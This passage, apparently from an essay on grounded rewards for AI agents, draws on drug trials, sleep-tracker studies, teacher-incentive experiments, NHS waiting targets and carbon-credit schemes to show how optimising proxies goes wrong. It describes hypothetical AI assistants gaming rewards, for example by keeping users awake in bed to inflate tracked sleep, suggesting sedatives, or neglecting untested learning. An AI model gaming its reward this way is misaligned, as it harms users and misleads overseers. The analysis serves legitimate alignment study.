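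*Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a small trial of another such drug, lorcainide, that could have served as an earlier warning. Nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of 47 on placebo. But among the patients whose heartbeats the researchers could still record in week six, only 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The trial's investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective treatment for irregular heartbeats. A reward averaged over the users still wearing their watches would have the same flaw, because it would leave out users who had died.

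*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the CAST result too far, to patients with quite different heart conditions. Most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had undergone surgery or angioplasty to restore blood flow to the heart. The paper attributes the deaths to scar tissue and to heart muscle that was still short of blood. If this is right, flecainide may be dangerous for one patient and useful for another, even though it suppresses extra beats in both.

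CAST partly supports Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards. Before the trial, a panel of cardiologists would probably have approved of the drugs, and only measuring the consequences showed that this was a mistake. But the trial had to count deaths to show it. A reward based on heart monitor readings would have been just as grounded, and it would also have favored the drugs.

### One drug in two diseases

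Ivabradine tests the heart-rate signal more directly, because it slows the heart without changing blood pressure or weakening the heart's contractions. Two large trials compared it with a placebo in patients whose resting heart rate was at least 70 beats per minute. *Ivabradine and outcomes in chronic heart failure (SHIFT)* (Swedberg, Komajda and colleagues, 2010) studied people whose hearts pumped too weakly. *Ivabradine in Stable Coronary Artery Disease without Clinical Heart Failure* (Fox, Ford and colleagues, 2014) covered the SIGNIFY trial, in patients with narrowed coronary arteries but no heart failure.

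| | SHIFT | SIGNIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,558 | 19,102 |
| Heart rate compared with placebo | 10.9 beats lower after 28 days | 9.9 beats lower after three months |
| Median follow-up | 22.9 months | 27.8 months |
| Main outcome | Cardiovascular death or hospital admission for worsening heart failure | Cardiovascular death or non-fatal heart attack |
| Main outcome, ivabradine vs placebo | 24% vs 29% | 6.8% vs 6.4% |
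| Death from any cause, ivabradine vs placebo | 16% vs 17% | 5.1% vs 4.8% |

In SHIFT, ivabradine clearly helped, mainly by keeping people out of hospital, though the small difference in total deaths could have been chance. In SIGNIFY, the drug lowered heart rate by almost the same amount but brought no benefit, and the slightly worse results among patients taking it could also have been chance.

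Fox and colleagues suggest that the heart beats fast for different reasons in the two diseases. In heart failure, the body's hormonal response to a weak heart damages it further in a vicious circle. Patients with stable coronary disease and a normally pumping heart have no such response. They conclude that a high heart rate was "only a marker of risk" for the SIGNIFY patients. In the earlier formula, b seems to be substantial in heart failure and close to zero in stable coronary disease.

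The comparison isn't perfect, because the trials counted different outcomes and SIGNIFY used higher doses. Fox and colleagues consider whether the drug slowed some hearts too much, but the data did not show such a pattern, according to *Heart rate modulation in stable coronary artery disease without clinical heart failure* (Perna, Vagnarelli and colleagues, 2016).

SIGNIFY followed up on a promising subgroup from an earlier trial, BEAUTIFUL. *Recent advances in treatment of heart failure* describes BEAUTIFUL, in which ivabradine lowered heart rate in 10,917 patients with coronary disease and a weakened heart but did not improve the main outcome. But patients who started with a heart rate of at least 70 seemed to benefit, and later analyses suggested a benefit especially in those with angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood flow to the heart. In SIGNIFY, among patients whose angina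 limited their activity, 7.6% of those on ivabradine died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, compared with 6.5% of those on placebo.

That result may also be due to chance. *A genetic model of ivabradine recapitulates results from randomized clinical trials* examined people with a gene variant that slows the heart in a similar way to the drug. It found a lower risk of heart failure, a higher risk of atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), and no sign of harm on a combined measure of cardiovascular death and heart attack.

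Among the patients with activity-limiting angina, symptoms improved in 24.0% of those on ivabradine and 18.8% of those on placebo, so asking them how they felt would not have revealed a problem. An assistant rewarded for lowering heart rate and reducing chest pain would have scored well on both measures in the group where the trial raised the most concern about heart attacks and deaths.

### Finding new ways to slow the heart

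Silver and Sutton want agents to discover strategies that human experts would miss. But each new strategy is in effect a new treatment, and evidence that an indicator tracked the outcome under earlier treatments may not apply to it. An assistant might find that its user's readings improve when the user takes beta-blockers, eats less, or quits a stressful job they love.

An assistant with one user has almost no chance of discovering for itself whether improving an indicator has also improved the outcome. SIGNIFY needed 19,102 patients to establish that lowering heart rate by ten beats per minute made no worthwhile difference to cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks, because under 3% of patients a year had either. The assistant would see its user's heart rate fall within weeks.

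A company with millions of users could do better by assigning strategies to users at random and counting hospital admissions and deaths, perhaps on a larger scale than any drug trial. That would be an advantage of learning from consequences. But the company would need to keep each strategy fixed long enough to see the results, while the assistant would be rewarded for switching to whatever lowered heart rates fastest.

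### What a sleep tracker measures

Sleeping more is closer to what a tired user wants, so sleep duration may look safer, but a wrist tracker only estimates it from movement and heart rate. Sleep laboratories use polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity.

These estimates are still better than people's memories. Giuntella, Saccardo and Sadoff (2025), in *Sleep*, gave Fitbits to university students in Pittsburgh. Over two-thirds of the students said they slept at least seven hours on a typical weeknight, but the trackers recorded only about a third doing so on at least three of five weeknights. Giuntella and colleagues cite studies that found Fitbits accurate enough to measure sleep duration across groups. One of these studies compared Fitbits with actigraphy, a standard medical method that also relies on movement, so both devices could mistake a person lying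 still for one who is asleep.

Trackers are less reliable for sleep stages, such as deep sleep and rapid-eye-movement sleep. Giuntella and colleagues say that, compared with polysomnography, trackers have acceptable sensitivity (the share of true sleep they record as sleep) but poor specificity (the share of waking time they record as waking).

Poor specificity gives an assistant an easy way to increase its reward. A sleep tracker might recognise 95% of sleep but only half of the time its wearer lies awake, counting the other half as sleep. A user who spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for six and a half of them would then be credited with about 6.9 hours. If the assistant persuades the user to lie awake in bed for another hour, the recorded total rises to 7.4 hours without any more sleep.

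A sedative can raise a sleep tracker's reading by lengthening sleep or by making the user lie stiller while awake, which the tracker can record as sleep. Giuntella and colleagues note that the 19 extra minutes of sleep their experiment produced were similar to the published effects of sleep medications, including the prescription drug zolpidem. A reward based on minutes of sleep would therefore be about the same for the experiment's intervention and for zolpidem. But zolpidem can leave people drowsy the next morning, and a few have walked or driven without being fully awake.

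Pursuing a better score can also make sleep worse. In 2017 the psychologist Kelly Baron and colleagues coined the word *orthosomnia* for an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect tracker data. They described three patients and warned that spending longer in bed to improve the numbers could aggravate insomnia. Three cases can't show how common this is, but the concern is plausible because a standard treatment for insomnia limits the time patients spend in bed. An assistant rewarded for hours of recorded sleep would recommend nearly the opposite.

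### Paying students to sleep

The Pittsburgh experiment is also the best evidence here that rewarding a tracker reading can do some good. Giuntella and colleagues randomly assigned 1,149 students to a control group or one of several treatments. In the main treatment, students received a bedtime reminder every weeknight for four weeks, and $4.75 the next day if their Fitbit recorded at least seven hours of sleep by 9 a.m.

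Before the payments began, students slept at least seven hours on about 44% of weeknights. The treatment raised that share by 11.5 percentage points and added 19 minutes of sleep to the average night. About eight of those minutes remained after the payments stopped. Giuntella and colleagues found no sign that students had cheated by lending their trackers to someone else.

The students' grades rose too, by 0.075 points on a four-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is roughly twice the average effect that an earlier review found for paying college students for academic performance, at less than a quarter of the cost. Paying for an indicator may have raised grades more than paying for grades does, perhaps because students know how to go to bed earlier but not how to get better grades.

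The statistical evidence for the higher grades is modest (p = 0.045), the gain had disappeared two semesters later, and short tests of mathematics and creativity showed no improvement. The only earlier field experiment of this kind, with severely sleep-deprived workers in India, increased their sleep at night but not their productivity.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from sleep itself. Students in the main treatment went to bed earlier, kept more regular hours, spent less time on screens in the evening and may have moved some studying to the morning. The mechanism hardly matters as long as students keep earning the money in the same way, but it becomes very important when an assistant might find another way to increase sleep. A sleeping pill, for example, could add the same 19 minutes without the earlier bedtime, the reduced screen time or the morning study.

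The payment had two other safeguards. It stopped at seven hours, so any time beyond that earned nothing. The students also chose how to reach the target themselves, and they had good reason to avoid methods that would make them feel terrible. Almost all of them already slept less than they thought they should. An assistant rewarded for every recorded hour of sleep would have no such limit and wouldn't feel the effects of the methods it chose.

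### Combining heart rate, sleep and steps

Silver and Sutton's fitness example uses several signals. Combining them averages out some of the noise in each, and it can discourage tricks that improve one signal but worsen another. For example, a sedative might add half an hour of sleep but leave the user too groggy for their usual morning walk.

The simple points formula nevertheless fails badly on the two interventions described here. In the sleep experiment, students slept 19 minutes longer, with no detectable change in resting heart rate or steps, which would earn about 0.3 points a day. In SIGNIFY, ivabradine lowered heart rate by 9.9 beats per minute, which would earn 9.9 points. The formula gives a drug that brought no overall benefit about thirty times as many points as a programme that seems to have improved students' grades.

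Different weights could reverse that ranking, but whoever chose them would already need to know the correct ranking. Alternatively, the reward could require all three signals to improve, but then the sleep programme would earn nothing, because heart rate and steps stayed the same. An assistant could still earn the reward by combining ivabradine, a sleeping pill and a slightly longer walk.

Prentice's most demanding condition also applies to a group of signals, which together would have to account for a treatment's entire effect on health. In SIGNIFY, 5.3% of patients on ivabradine developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 3.8% on placebo. Resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps could all look normal in a patient who had developed this irregular heartbeat.

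## Neglect of what is not measured

A student who gets a better mark in Spanish has usually learned some Spanish, so in that respect an exam result is a more reliable indicator than resting heart rate, which a pill can lower. But a written exam doesn't measure pronunciation, the confidence to start a conversation with a stranger, or whether the student will still want to read Spanish novels next year. These are *unmeasured goods*, things people value that do not enter the reward. A tutor rewarded for marks has a reason to spend less time on them, even if every mark is honest and accurate.

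### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One example was the argument over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing and focus on the basic skills on the test.

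In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer has noisy measurements of some of them and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured unit. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task by weighing the pay against the burden of the work. That burden depends on all the tasks together, since an hour spent on one leaves less time and energy for the others. A bonus therefore makes the worker try harder overall and shifts effort towards the tasks that earn it.

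Suppose a teacher teaches basic skills, which the school can test, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. In simplified notation, the best bonus rate for test scores is

(B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + N)

B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more teaching of thinking. Each extra unit of basic skills taught reduces the teaching of thinking by k. N is zero for a perfectly accurate test and grows with the noise in the scores and the teacher's dislike of unpredictable income.

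If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and the test is perfect, the best bonus is 0.5 when k is 0.25. It falls to zero when k reaches 0.5, and beyond that the school would do better to dock teachers' pay for high scores. If the tasks are *complements*, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier, k is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than it would if it cared only about basic skills. At a k of −0.25, the best bonus is 1.5. Whether a bonus for the measured task helps or hurts therefore depends largely on k, which has to be estimated by observing real teachers.

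Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful his work is. A job done with no care is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours. On a fixed fee, he will work those hours and divide them between speed and care however the homeowner asks, because he gains nothing by doing otherwise. If there is any bonus for speed, every hour he spends on care costs him money, so he stops taking care. The homeowner should therefore offer no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

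This works because the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and follow instructions about how to spend his time. An agent that learns everything from reward would do neither, because it can't learn from a reward that never changes. The case for weak incentives applies better to a tutor built on a language model, since light training on exam results might preserve most of the teaching habits it had already learned.

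### Ten hours a week

Suppose a tutor has ten hours a week with a student and spends *a* hours on tested skills and *b* on untested ones. The exam score is √a, and the value of the lessons to the student is √a + √b. The square roots mean that each extra hour on either kind of skill teaches less than the one before.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Exam score | Value to the student |
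|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The student benefits most when the tutor splits the ten hours evenly between tested and untested skills. A tutor rewarded only for the exam score spends all ten hours on tested skills, which raises the score from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the value to the student from 4.47 to 3.16.

Most of the harm comes from moving the last hour of teaching from untested to tested material. Moving the first two hours raises the score by 0.41 and reduces the benefit to the student by only 0.09. Moving the last hour raises the score by just 0.16 and reduces the benefit by 0.84, because it leaves the student with no untested teaching. A teacher under mild pressure might stop at seven hours of tested material and do almost no harm. A thorough optimiser moves the tenth hour too, because doing so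 still raises the score.

The example assumes that the student gets ten hours of teaching either way, which favors the unrewarded tutor. If a tutor without a bonus gives only four hours, evenly split, the value is 2.83. Ten hours of pure exam preparation is better than that, and better than an even split of any total below five hours. A crude incentive can therefore be an improvement where people are doing very little.

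### Why the omitted goods go to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of this result for artificial agents. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the state of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. The robot then keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as the limit on possible states allows.

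The proof assumes that every attribute uses up some of that limit and has a floor below which it cannot go. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must then be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use what this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score, so the state would not be final. In the ten-hour example, this trade removes the last hour of untested teaching.

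That isn't necessarily a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem is about when it isn't. Write U(s) for the person's utility in state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the requirement that s be possible. The theorem concerns the set of states where

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u.

Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. An attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough, and, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u must be closed and bounded. The second condition means, loosely, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. This is usually because of diminishing returns, since the ninth unit of something does less good than the first, while the resources it takes from everything else become more and more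 valuable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so choosing a better pair doesn't solve the problem.

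The most important assumption is that the attributes compete, meaning that the robot can always lower an omitted attribute without lowering any of the others, and that doing so frees resources to raise the proxy. The assumption fails for reading if reading well helps a student to answer maths questions, and a tutor rewarded only for maths would then have to keep teaching reading. This is the same issue as the sign of k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula.

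The prediction of unlimited harm also requires that the unmeasured attributes can fall very far. Hours of conversation practice can't fall below zero, so neglecting them does limited damage. But if the tutor can persuade a student to study until three in the morning, the unmeasured attributes include sleep, friendships and mental health, which can get much worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies, one of which is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. A school could do something similar by fixing the timetable, so that the tutor could raise scores only by making better use of the hours already set aside for tested skills. This remedy is generally hard to apply, because the designer must protect many things that nobody has written down.

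The other is to keep changing the proxy. At each check, the person rewards the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. If a student gets seven hours on tested skills and three on untested ones, another hour is worth about 0.19 on tested skills and 0.29 on untested ones, so the reward should switch to the untested skills for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates make the person better off, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. But their model assumes the person can see every attribute at each check, and a school usually leaves a skill out of its exams because it has no good way to measure it.

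### Teaching to the test

Schools have used exam results as incentives for decades, so there is a good deal of evidence on how much tested and untested learning differ. The simplest way to measure the difference is to compare scores on the exam that carries the reward with scores on another exam in the same subject that doesn't. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports Daniel Koretz's estimate that rewarding teachers in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, with much smaller gains on another test. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Researchers call the extra gain on the rewarded test *score inflation*. In Chicago, Brian Jacob similarly found that penalties for low scores raised results most on the skills that the high-stakes exam tested.

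Glewwe and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. For two years, a Dutch charity offered teachers in 50 of the schools prizes based on the whole school's district exam results. The prizes included suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. To stop schools from leaving out weak pupils, the formula gave a very low score to any enrolled pupil who missed the exam.

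By the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. About two-thirds of that gain came from more pupils sitting the exam. The share who took it rose by seven percentage points, while the dropout rate stayed the same. Among pupils who sat the exam, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also set a separate exam that earned no prizes, and the estimated effect on those scores was close to zero.

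Observations of the teachers fit this picture. They were absent about a fifth of the time before the programme and no less often during it, and they set no more homework, but more schools ran exam preparation sessions. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write in the answer, which suggests that they partly learned to guess instead of leaving a blank. A year after the programme ended, the schools' advantage on the formula had disappeared.

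The trial is good evidence that teachers aimed narrowly at the reward, but weaker evidence that they neglected anything. Scores on the unrewarded exam did not fall, and neither did attendance or homework, so the prizes seem to have led teachers to add some exam preparation without otherwise changing their teaching. The estimates are also imprecise. The difference between the effects on the two exams could be due to chance, and Glewwe and colleagues cannot rule out moderate gains in broader learning. The prizes were offered for only two years, so the trial is limited evidence about a permanent scheme, which might have encouraged teachers to invest in their pupils' long-term progress.

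### Pupils near the pass mark

Rewarding schools for exam results can also lead them to neglect some pupils. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, American schools faced penalties if too few pupils reached a "proficient" score. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and a class includes pupils who score 20, 48 and 90. Raising the second pupil's score by two points produces an extra pass. Raising the first pupil's score by twenty points is a far bigger achievement but produces no extra pass, and neither does helping the third pupil, who is already above the pass mark.

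In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after the No Child Left Behind Act and after a similar local reform in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the least advantaged. The evidence for gains at the top was mixed. They conclude that the choice of pass mark affects how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. In a set of slides, they quote a press account from someone whose school openly sorted its pupils: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The school also crossed off pupils who were certain to pass.

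The school recorded the score of the pupil who got 20, but the reward was based on the number of passes, so her progress didn't count. Neglect can therefore come from how a reward combines measurements as well as from what it fails to measure. Neglect caused by how measurements are combined is easier to fix, because the designer already has the data.

### When unrewarded learning rises too

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial of a bonus formula that avoids the pass-mark problem. The trial covered 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. Teachers in 200 of them could earn a bonus for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average maths and language score, above a small threshold in the first year. Bonuses averaged around 3% of a year's salary. Every pupil counted towards the average, so neglecting any of them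 could reduce a teacher's bonus.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without rewards | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
| Basis of the reward | School average on district exams | Improvement in average maths and language scores |
| Effect on rewarded exams after two years | 0.14 | 0.27 in maths, 0.17 in language |
| Effect on unrewarded exams after two years | About zero | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |

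In India, teacher bonuses raised scores in two subjects that did not count toward the bonuses. They also raised scores by at least 0.1 standard deviations for pupils at every starting level, including the weakest.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked hard for score inflation. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both new and repeated questions, on both written and multiple-choice questions, and on questions that tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form. The gains in science and social studies seem to have spilled over from maths and language. Once they accounted for each pupil's improvement in maths and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to the other two subjects. Teachers apparently did nothing special for science, but the pupils could read better, which helped them in their other subjects.

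They offer two reasons why India may be especially favourable for such a scheme. The first is that teachers were doing little to begin with. A national survey had found a quarter of them absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching, so there was plenty of room for extra effort, as with the tutor who gives only four hours. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more. The second reason is that preparing for exams in India may not be very different from good teaching.

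In a simple model of this second reason, a teacher can spend each hour on good teaching or on drilling for the exam. An hour of good teaching adds f₁ to what pupils really learn and g₁ to their scores, and an hour of drilling adds f₂ and g₂. A teacher paid for scores will drill if g₂ is larger than g₁, and pupils lose f₁ − f₂ of real learning for each hour switched to drilling. This loss is small if drilling teaches nearly as much as good teaching does.

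The Indian result is a serious counterexample to the idea that rewarding one outcome must harm the others. But all the outcomes were scores on written tests of school subjects. The study neither rewarded nor measured curiosity and creative thinking, which opponents of test-based pay were worried about.

### Trials of AI tutors

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring with nearly a thousand maths students at a high school in Turkey. After a lesson, some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their notes and textbooks. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. All the students then took an exam without help.

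The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice than the group with no AI and about the same in the exam. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for the answers.

If the reward had been success in practice, both chatbots would have looked like excellent tutors. The neglected skill was solving problems alone, which only the exam measured. This supports Silver and Sutton's choice of exam results as the reward for an educational assistant, since they would have revealed the ordinary chatbot's failure and the other's lack of benefit. A thumbs-up from the students would have been less reliable, because those with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less.

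Nobody trained either chatbot on exam results, though, so the trial leaves open what an agent would do if it were optimising them.

### What an exam-rewarded tutor would neglect

In a school, the scarce resource is mostly the teacher's time. Software can teach a million students at once, so a tutor of this kind has less reason than a Chicago teacher to give up on the pupil with 20 marks. But the student's time is still scarce, which makes one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies less useful. They suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive for the first worker doesn't distract the second. A school could use software to teach grammar and have a person teach conversation, but both would take up the same student's time. As the software got better at persuading students to do another hour of grammar, they would spend less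 time on conversation.

Things that help raise the measured score should be fairly safe from neglect. A Spanish tutor rewarded for its students' marks on a written exam would still teach vocabulary, grammar and reading. It would probably also keep students interested enough to study, though anxiety about failing might motivate them just as well. It would include speaking practice only if that was an efficient way to teach words. The tutor would probably neglect pronunciation, slang, jokes and books outside the syllabus. If the reward depended only on passing, it would have no reason to teach a student who was already certain to pass.

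The most serious losses would probably be outside Spanish. A student's Spanish mark doesn't fall when her history essay is late or she stops seeing her friends, unless things get so bad that her Spanish suffers too. A human tutor would normally notice and ease off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a robot's reward to an employment contract, which can never list everything the employer cares about. It argues that employees fill the gaps, as the tutor does, because they weigh the consequences of doing what their community considers wrong, and it concludes that developers will have to build something equivalent into AI. The same concern for community norms may also partly explain why unrewarded learning didn't fall in Kenya or India.

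If the Indian results are any guide, neglect would probably be mildest with beginners, because early learning helps with almost everything. It should get worse as students approach full marks, because more of the marks they still lack depend on exam technique rather than general knowledge.

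## Gaming a target within its rules

In the early 2000s, the English National Health Service (NHS) set family doctors a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. In many areas, patients then couldn't book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Someone who rang on Monday to arrange a visit for Friday had to ring again on Wednesday. The appointments were all within 48 hours of the call, so the figures were accurate, but anyone who wanted to plan ahead was worse off. A voter raised this with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign, and *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the question seemed to baffle him.

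*Gaming* means raising a measure in a way that follows the rules and leaves the reading true, but defeats the measure's purpose. The 48-hour booking rule was gaming because it didn't give patients the quicker access that the target was for. If receptionists had written down false dates, the reading would have been false, which is measurement tampering. If doctors had met the target by spending less time with each patient, they would have neglected something unmeasured, but patients would still have got quicker access.

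Bevan and Hood use "gaming" more broadly, defining it as "reactive subversion". This includes "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies. Some of their examples involve falsified records.

### Eight minutes and four hours

From 2001, the government published star ratings for NHS organisations in England, based on about 50 measures, including a small set of key targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. One key target required ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. By the end of 2002–03, the first year it counted towards the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

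Ambulance services could raise this figure without driving faster. The share of calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. Some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where an ambulance can reach more people within eight minutes, at the expense of rural patients. The classification rules also led some services to put patients in urgent need behind less serious cases that counted towards the target. In a third of services, inspectors found that staff had gone beyond gaming and "corrected" response times to under eight minutes.

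Emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood list several methods that hospitals used to meet this target and a related one:

| What hospitals did | How it helped the figures |
|---|---|
| Brought in extra staff for the period when waits were counted | Waits were shorter during that period |
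| Cancelled operations scheduled for the same period | Staff and beds became available for emergencies |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside the building | The four-hour clock had not started |
| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | A separate target required a bed within 12 hours |

These methods did very different amounts of harm. Bringing in extra staff helped the patients who came that week and misled only people who took the week as typical. Keeping patients in ambulances shortened nobody's wait and kept those ambulances from answering other calls. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, or counted time that the hospital didn't.

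The eight-minute limit has the same flaw as the pass mark in Chicago's schools, because once a crew is certain to be late, the target gives it no reason to hurry. Bevan and Hood call the crowding of results around a cut-off a *threshold effect*. They also describe a *ratchet effect*, in which managers hold back because a very good result this year would raise next year's target. They quote the economist Alec Nove on Soviet factories, where "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A fitness assistant would have the same reason to hold back if its designers raised the step target every month based on the user's last total.

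### Whether patients waited less

Nobody had systematically audited the NHS figures, and Bevan and Hood concluded they couldn't tell how much of the improvement was genuine. A comparison with Scotland gives part of the answer. England and Scotland had largely the same health policies until 1999, when the UK government handed control of health in Scotland to a new Scottish administration. Scotland kept some limits on waiting times but did not threaten its managers with dismissal for missing them.

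*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared changes in waits for non-emergency hospital treatment in England and Scotland. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for such treatment, without a matching fall in emergency admissions. Death rates showed no sign of worse care.

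Propper and colleagues found some gaming. Patients stopped counting towards the target if a hospital removed them from its waiting list or suspended them, for example because they were temporarily unfit for surgery. When the share of patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, hospitals suspended about 2% more patients, removed nearly 3% more and admitted just under 1% more. Propper and colleagues suspect that the suspensions and removals were either sensible management or too limited to affect patients' health overall. But their health measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and some of those removed may never have had treatment.

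These figures also count waiting only from when a doctor decides to admit the patient, so they would miss any earlier delay. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes research by Marques and colleagues showing that official waits fell drastically from 2006 to 2009, but patients' total waiting time did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. Such delays probably don't explain the earlier improvement, because English hospitals added 8% more patients to their lists relative to Scotland after the targets came in, whereas hospitals that were holding patients back would have added fewer.

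The comparison with Scotland also shows that weak incentives don't guarantee informative figures. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) found that the proportion of patients waiting over six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data. Scotland's published figures left out anyone with an exemption code, such as people who had turned down an admission date or whose treatment doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002, about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting had such a code. Without them, Scotland appeared to be meeting its 12-month limit, which it would have missed under England's counting rules.

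The best evidence that a gamed target can still do good comes from emergency departments. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined visits to English hospitals between 2011 and 2013 and found a very large spike in the number of patients whose stay ended right at four hours. They estimated the effect of the four-hour target by comparing this pattern with the one expected without a target. Affected patients waited 19 minutes (about 8%) less. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, apparently just to end their emergency department stay in time, since these patients used few additional resources after admission. These extra admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

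Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%. The fall was larger where the target shortened waits more, but it did not vary with how much the target increased admissions, which suggests that faster treatment saved lives. The estimate assumes that the patients doctors rushed through were otherwise similar to the rest. Gruber and colleagues found no difference in the characteristics they could observe.

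Bevan himself later argued in a *British Medical Journal* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), that targets had brought real improvements in care. Hospital waiting times work fairly well as targets because one obvious way to shorten a queue is to treat the people in it. Gaming them also has a limit, since a hospital can suspend only so many patients from its waiting list before people complain.

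### Making waste in order to destroy it

Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce an unwanted gas called HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a plant could therefore earn about 12,000 carbon credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed instead of releasing. Industrialised countries could buy these credits and count them towards their own emission targets.

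Suppose a plant produces 20 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and used to release all of it. It now burns the gas and earns 240,000 credits a year. At €20 each, roughly the 2008 price, the credits bring in €4.8 million. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* explains that destroying the gas costs less than the credits are worth, so the plant makes a profit and the climate benefits.

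The plant could then run its process less carefully, produce 40 tonnes of HFC-23, burn all of it and earn €9.6 million. It would really have produced and destroyed the 40 tonnes. But it would still release nothing, just as when it burned 20 tonnes, so the extra 240,000 credits would represent no reduction. If the buyers used all 480,000 credits to emit more carbon dioxide, total emissions would be 240,000 tonnes higher than if the scheme had never existed.

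Real plants behaved much like this one. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that HCFC-22 plants in the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme for developing countries, produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later studied Russian plants in a related scheme, some of which also earned credits for destroying waste sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a more potent greenhouse gas. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, one plant's waste SF₆ rose from 2% of its useful output before the credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Production of the useful chemicals did not rise to match. Schneider estimates that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million excess credits.

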